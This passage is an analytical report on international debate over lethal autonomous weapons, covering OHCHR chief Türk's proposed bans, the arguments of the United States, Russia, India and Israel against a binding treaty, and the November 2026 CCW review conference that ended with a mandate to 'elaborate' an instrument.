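Türk clearly shares two of these arguments, on accountability and on the need for human judgement. His November 2026 call to ban weapons that target people also fits the argument from dignity. In the reported passages of his statements, he does not go through the three right-to-life tests or connect these weapons with discrimination or privacy. OHCHR may have made some of these arguments in its legal briefing in New York in May 2025.

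Türk's two November prohibitions are very close to those of the Red Cross and narrower than his September wording. They go further than Guterres's 2024 formula because Türk would ban a weapon that targets people even if it could comply with humanitarian law.

Human Rights Watch asks for more than Türk did in November. It wants a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as war. Türk's reported demand has no rules for weapons that remain legal. Human Rights Watch wants the operators of those weapons to understand the system and be able to intervene, and it wants limits on where and for how long the weapons operate.

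Türk's reported statements also do not mention the use of these weapons by police or at borders. This is surprising for a human rights office, because the Red Cross already makes the case for a treaty on battlefield use, where human rights law adds least.

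## The case against a binding treaty and the points in dispute

The United States, Russia, India and Israel accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they resist new binding rules, especially rules that a majority might write outside Geneva. All four sent replies in May 2024 for the Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly (A/79/88).

The United States voted for resolution 78/241, which requested the Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons. Russia and India voted against it, and Israel abstained. The vote was not on a treaty, and in its submission for the report Russia "welcomes" the resolution it had voted against less than five months earlier.

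### What the four governments argue

Israel and the United States make the legal argument most directly. Israel wrote that existing law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. The United States wrote that humanitarian law already contains the necessary prohibitions and restrictions. It and six allies, including Britain, Japan and Poland, have drafted articles that explain how to apply them. Under these articles, states would not deploy any weapon that by its nature cannot comply with the law. They could use other autonomous weapons if each attack met the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Soldiers who relied on such a weapon would have to do so in good faith, given what they knew at the time.

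Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new limits and thought even non-binding rules of conduct were premature. India was open to an agreement on reducing risks, as long as the agreement took account of existing legal obligations and national jurisdiction, and it did not say that existing law is enough.

The four are further from Türk on human control. Israel wrote that international law does not require human control over weapons, and that control is only one possible way to obey the rules. The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" because it thinks the real issue is whether a machine carries out its commander's intentions, and it expects computers to do some tasks better than people. Russia agreed that humans should have control but wanted each state to choose the method. It would also let "an upper-level control system" step in instead of a human operator, which, read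 literally, would allow one machine to supervise another.

The lack of a definition matters most to Russia and India. Russia proposed to cover only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition", which might exclude many loitering munitions. India wanted the Geneva group to prioritise definitions, and Israel insisted that the talks stay limited to *lethal* systems. The United States was less concerned about wording than about what a broad rule would cover, and pointed out that the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems have selected and engaged targets for decades without legal controversy.

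This complaint has lost some of its force because states now have an agreed characterisation, although they do not yet share a view of what it covers. On 4 September 2026 the Geneva group adopted by consensus a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls this wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The adopted wording is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit fires, and where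 these roles change during the fighting, nobody can say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording did not change the meaning.

All four governments also expect benefits. The United States gave the example of a missile that locks on to its target after launch, which can hit a moving truck more precisely than an unguided weapon and with less danger to people nearby. India and Israel wrote that the technology could help armies comply with humanitarian law. Russia expected fewer mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state or by their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Heyns, by contrast, wanted people involved partly because their beliefs sometimes lead them to spare an enemy. The printed replies contain no casualty figures to support the claim of greater accuracy. The claim is plausible for a missile aimed at a ship or a radar,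 but much less certain for a machine that has to distinguish fighters from civilians.

The four agree most fully on the forum: they prefer the CCW because it brings together military and legal experts, works by consensus and, as India's reply put it, strikes a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Russia called a move to any other forum counterproductive, and India and the United States warned of parallel or conflicting rules.

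The case against a binding treaty is serious. Existing law already prohibits the use of weapons that cannot meet its requirements. A ban based on what a machine can do might remove weapons that spare civilians, and a treaty without the main producers would bind mostly states that were not going to build the weapons. Not all opponents of a treaty want the weapons. Japan wrote that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement and that states should not permit them internationally. But it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, because it thought rules would work only if the technologically advanced states took part.

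### Whether present law is enough

Supporters of a treaty mostly accept the opponents' description of the law. Ireland agreed that weapons that cannot comply with the law are already illegal, and Italy wrote that there is no legal vacuum. Both still want new rules, because general principles leave many questions unanswered when a machine applies them.

Suppose a commander releases munitions that search for tanks, and tests show that they mistake one farm vehicle in fifty for a tank. Current law requires her to take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians. It does not set an acceptable error rate, limit how long the munitions may search, or require that someone be able to recall them. Treaty supporters want binding rules on at least some of these points, while Israel and the United States would rather judge each use in context.

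The two sides disagree less about which limits to place on autonomous weapons than about whether to make them obligatory. In 2023 the Geneva group, including Russia and the United States, agreed that states should "when necessary" limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Russia listed almost the same limits in its 2024 reply as ways to exercise control. The two sides still dispute who decides when the limits are necessary.

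At present each state judges the legality of its own weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons for legality, and opponents of a treaty rely on these reviews. But Russia itself noted that the protocol does not say how to conduct a review or require states to publish the results. Russia used this to argue against a common procedure, but it is at least as strong an argument for one, because outsiders cannot check unpublished reviews.

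Existing law covers the clearest cases and lets the governments that own the weapons decide the rest. It also allows an accurate machine to attack enemy soldiers. A state that wants to ban such attacks, as Türk does, needs a new rule and has to justify it mainly on ethical grounds.

### Human rights law in a weapons treaty

Russia wrote that human rights, the principles of humanity and the public conscience cannot by themselves be sufficient grounds for restricting a weapon. The United States and Israel made a similar point less directly when they praised the CCW for its focus on humanitarian law. A reasonable argument for their position is that human rights law rarely changes what is lawful in combat, so adding it to a weapons protocol could prevent agreement without protecting many more people.

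Many supporters of a treaty still want it to include human rights law. West African states, meeting in Freetown in April 2024, called for a binding instrument in accordance with both humanitarian and human rights law. OHCHR's legal briefing in New York in May 2025 covered human rights law but did not lead to its inclusion in a draft.

The scope of the text drafted in Geneva made human rights law hard to fit in. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, begins with a phrase that limits the characterisation of the weapons to "the scope of the application of the CCW". The phrase is in square brackets, which in UN drafts mark words that states have not agreed. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that delegations worked on the draft from 2 to 6 March 2026. Removing the brackets or the phrase would have made little difference, because the convention itself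 covers wars between states and civil wars but expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

The wording on loss of life that the group adopted in September narrows the text further. Human rights law limits force that injures as well as force that kills. A police robot that chose people in a crowd and fired rubber bullets at them would raise an obvious human rights problem, but it might not count as a *lethal* autonomous weapon.

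A wider forum does not automatically solve this, as Opinio Juris found in the UN talks on military AI. For the CCW, the realistic aim is probably just a clause confirming that human rights law continues to apply. Rules for police and border guards would need a different treaty.

### Consensus or a majority

Both sides can cite the CCW's record. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, dates the last new CCW law regulating weapons to 30 years earlier. That is fair if one leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. States negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) much faster outside the convention, but the United States, Russia, India and Israel have joined neither.

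Support for negotiations did grow under the consensus rule. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. Both counts come from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, as Automated Decision Research is its monitoring arm.

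Reaching consensus weakened the text of the September report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes it as "significantly watered down". Türkiye joined the consensus but, according to a United Nations transcript, put on record its own interpretation that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

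Negotiating by consensus makes sense if the reluctant powers are bargaining over terms, but less so if they do not want binding rules on any terms, which seems to be Russia's position in its 2024 reply. In that case, supporters would have to choose between a treaty without those powers and no treaty.

### Whether machines already select and kill people

Armed forces have long used autonomous weapons such as Aegis and Patriot against missiles and aircraft. There is much less evidence that anyone has used autonomous weapons to hunt people.

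In its 2024 reply, Moldova says such weapons were first used against people in 2020, during the Libyan civil war, "as claimed in a Security Council report". Moldova was right to call this a claim. The 2026 reports that fully autonomous Russian drones killed three Ukrainians are more specific, but they are also allegations, and Türk's reaction does not confirm them.

It would be difficult to confirm that a drone had picked its own target, because a car hit by such a drone looks the same as one hit by a drone that a pilot steered. Jamming adds to the difficulty. A drone that loses its radio link may continue towards a target that its pilot has already chosen, which is not autonomous target selection. Investigators would need the drone's software or records to show that no person had picked the target.

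Campaigners sometimes blur this distinction. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was in use on the battlefield. That phrase also covers decision support software, which falls outside the ICRC's definition. The State of Palestine made a good case for a wider definition in 2024, arguing that a person who clicks a button without considering the target adds only a "nominal human input" and that the system should still count as autonomous. Many more attacks may count as autonomous under that test than under the ICRC's, but proving that one did would require showing what the person at the button knew and considered.

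Fully autonomous attacks on people may well have happened, but the reports do not prove it. The case for a treaty does not depend on such attacks, since states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Proof would make the matter more urgent, but it might also make agreement harder, because an army that finds a weapon useful in war is less likely to give it up.

### The review conference of November 2026

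The review conference opened on 16 November 2026, soon after Türk's call for a treaty. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Global Issues reported. Russia blocked the agenda the same day, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty, but his article gives the most detailed account of the drafting.

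A clear majority wanted binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and press reports put the number at nearly or just over 100. Some of the 98 may not be among the convention's 128 parties, since the campaign's August count included states outside the convention. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, Bot Mutiny reports.

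According to Løvold, all the operative parts of the main proposal were in square brackets by Thursday evening. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference had been removed.

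Løvold and the *Guardian* both name Russia as the state that held out at the end. Løvold adds that Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said only that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate". The United States, by contrast, opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but in his account of the last hours he describes only Russian objections to "negotiate".

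Early on Saturday 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The quotation comes from Løvold, not the final document, but it matches the *Guardian*'s wording and what Thöni told reporters. Thöni says in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, that the work should take place over the next two years, which means until late 2028.

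The *Guardian* reported that the talks had collapsed, while the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a significant step forward. The attempt to get a treaty mandate failed, but the new mandate is some progress. The group of experts previously had a mandate to produce *elements* of an instrument, and it now has one to produce the instrument itself.

The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. States could fulfil it with a political declaration, or with a text that mixes obligations and advice. The mandate may not require bans either. Thöni expects the work to show which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation, but the words that pointed to this two-tier result had been removed from the draft before dawn. Any one of the 128 parties can still block the outcome in 2028. The reported wording also omits human rights law, so those who want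 it included will have to argue for it again in the new talks.
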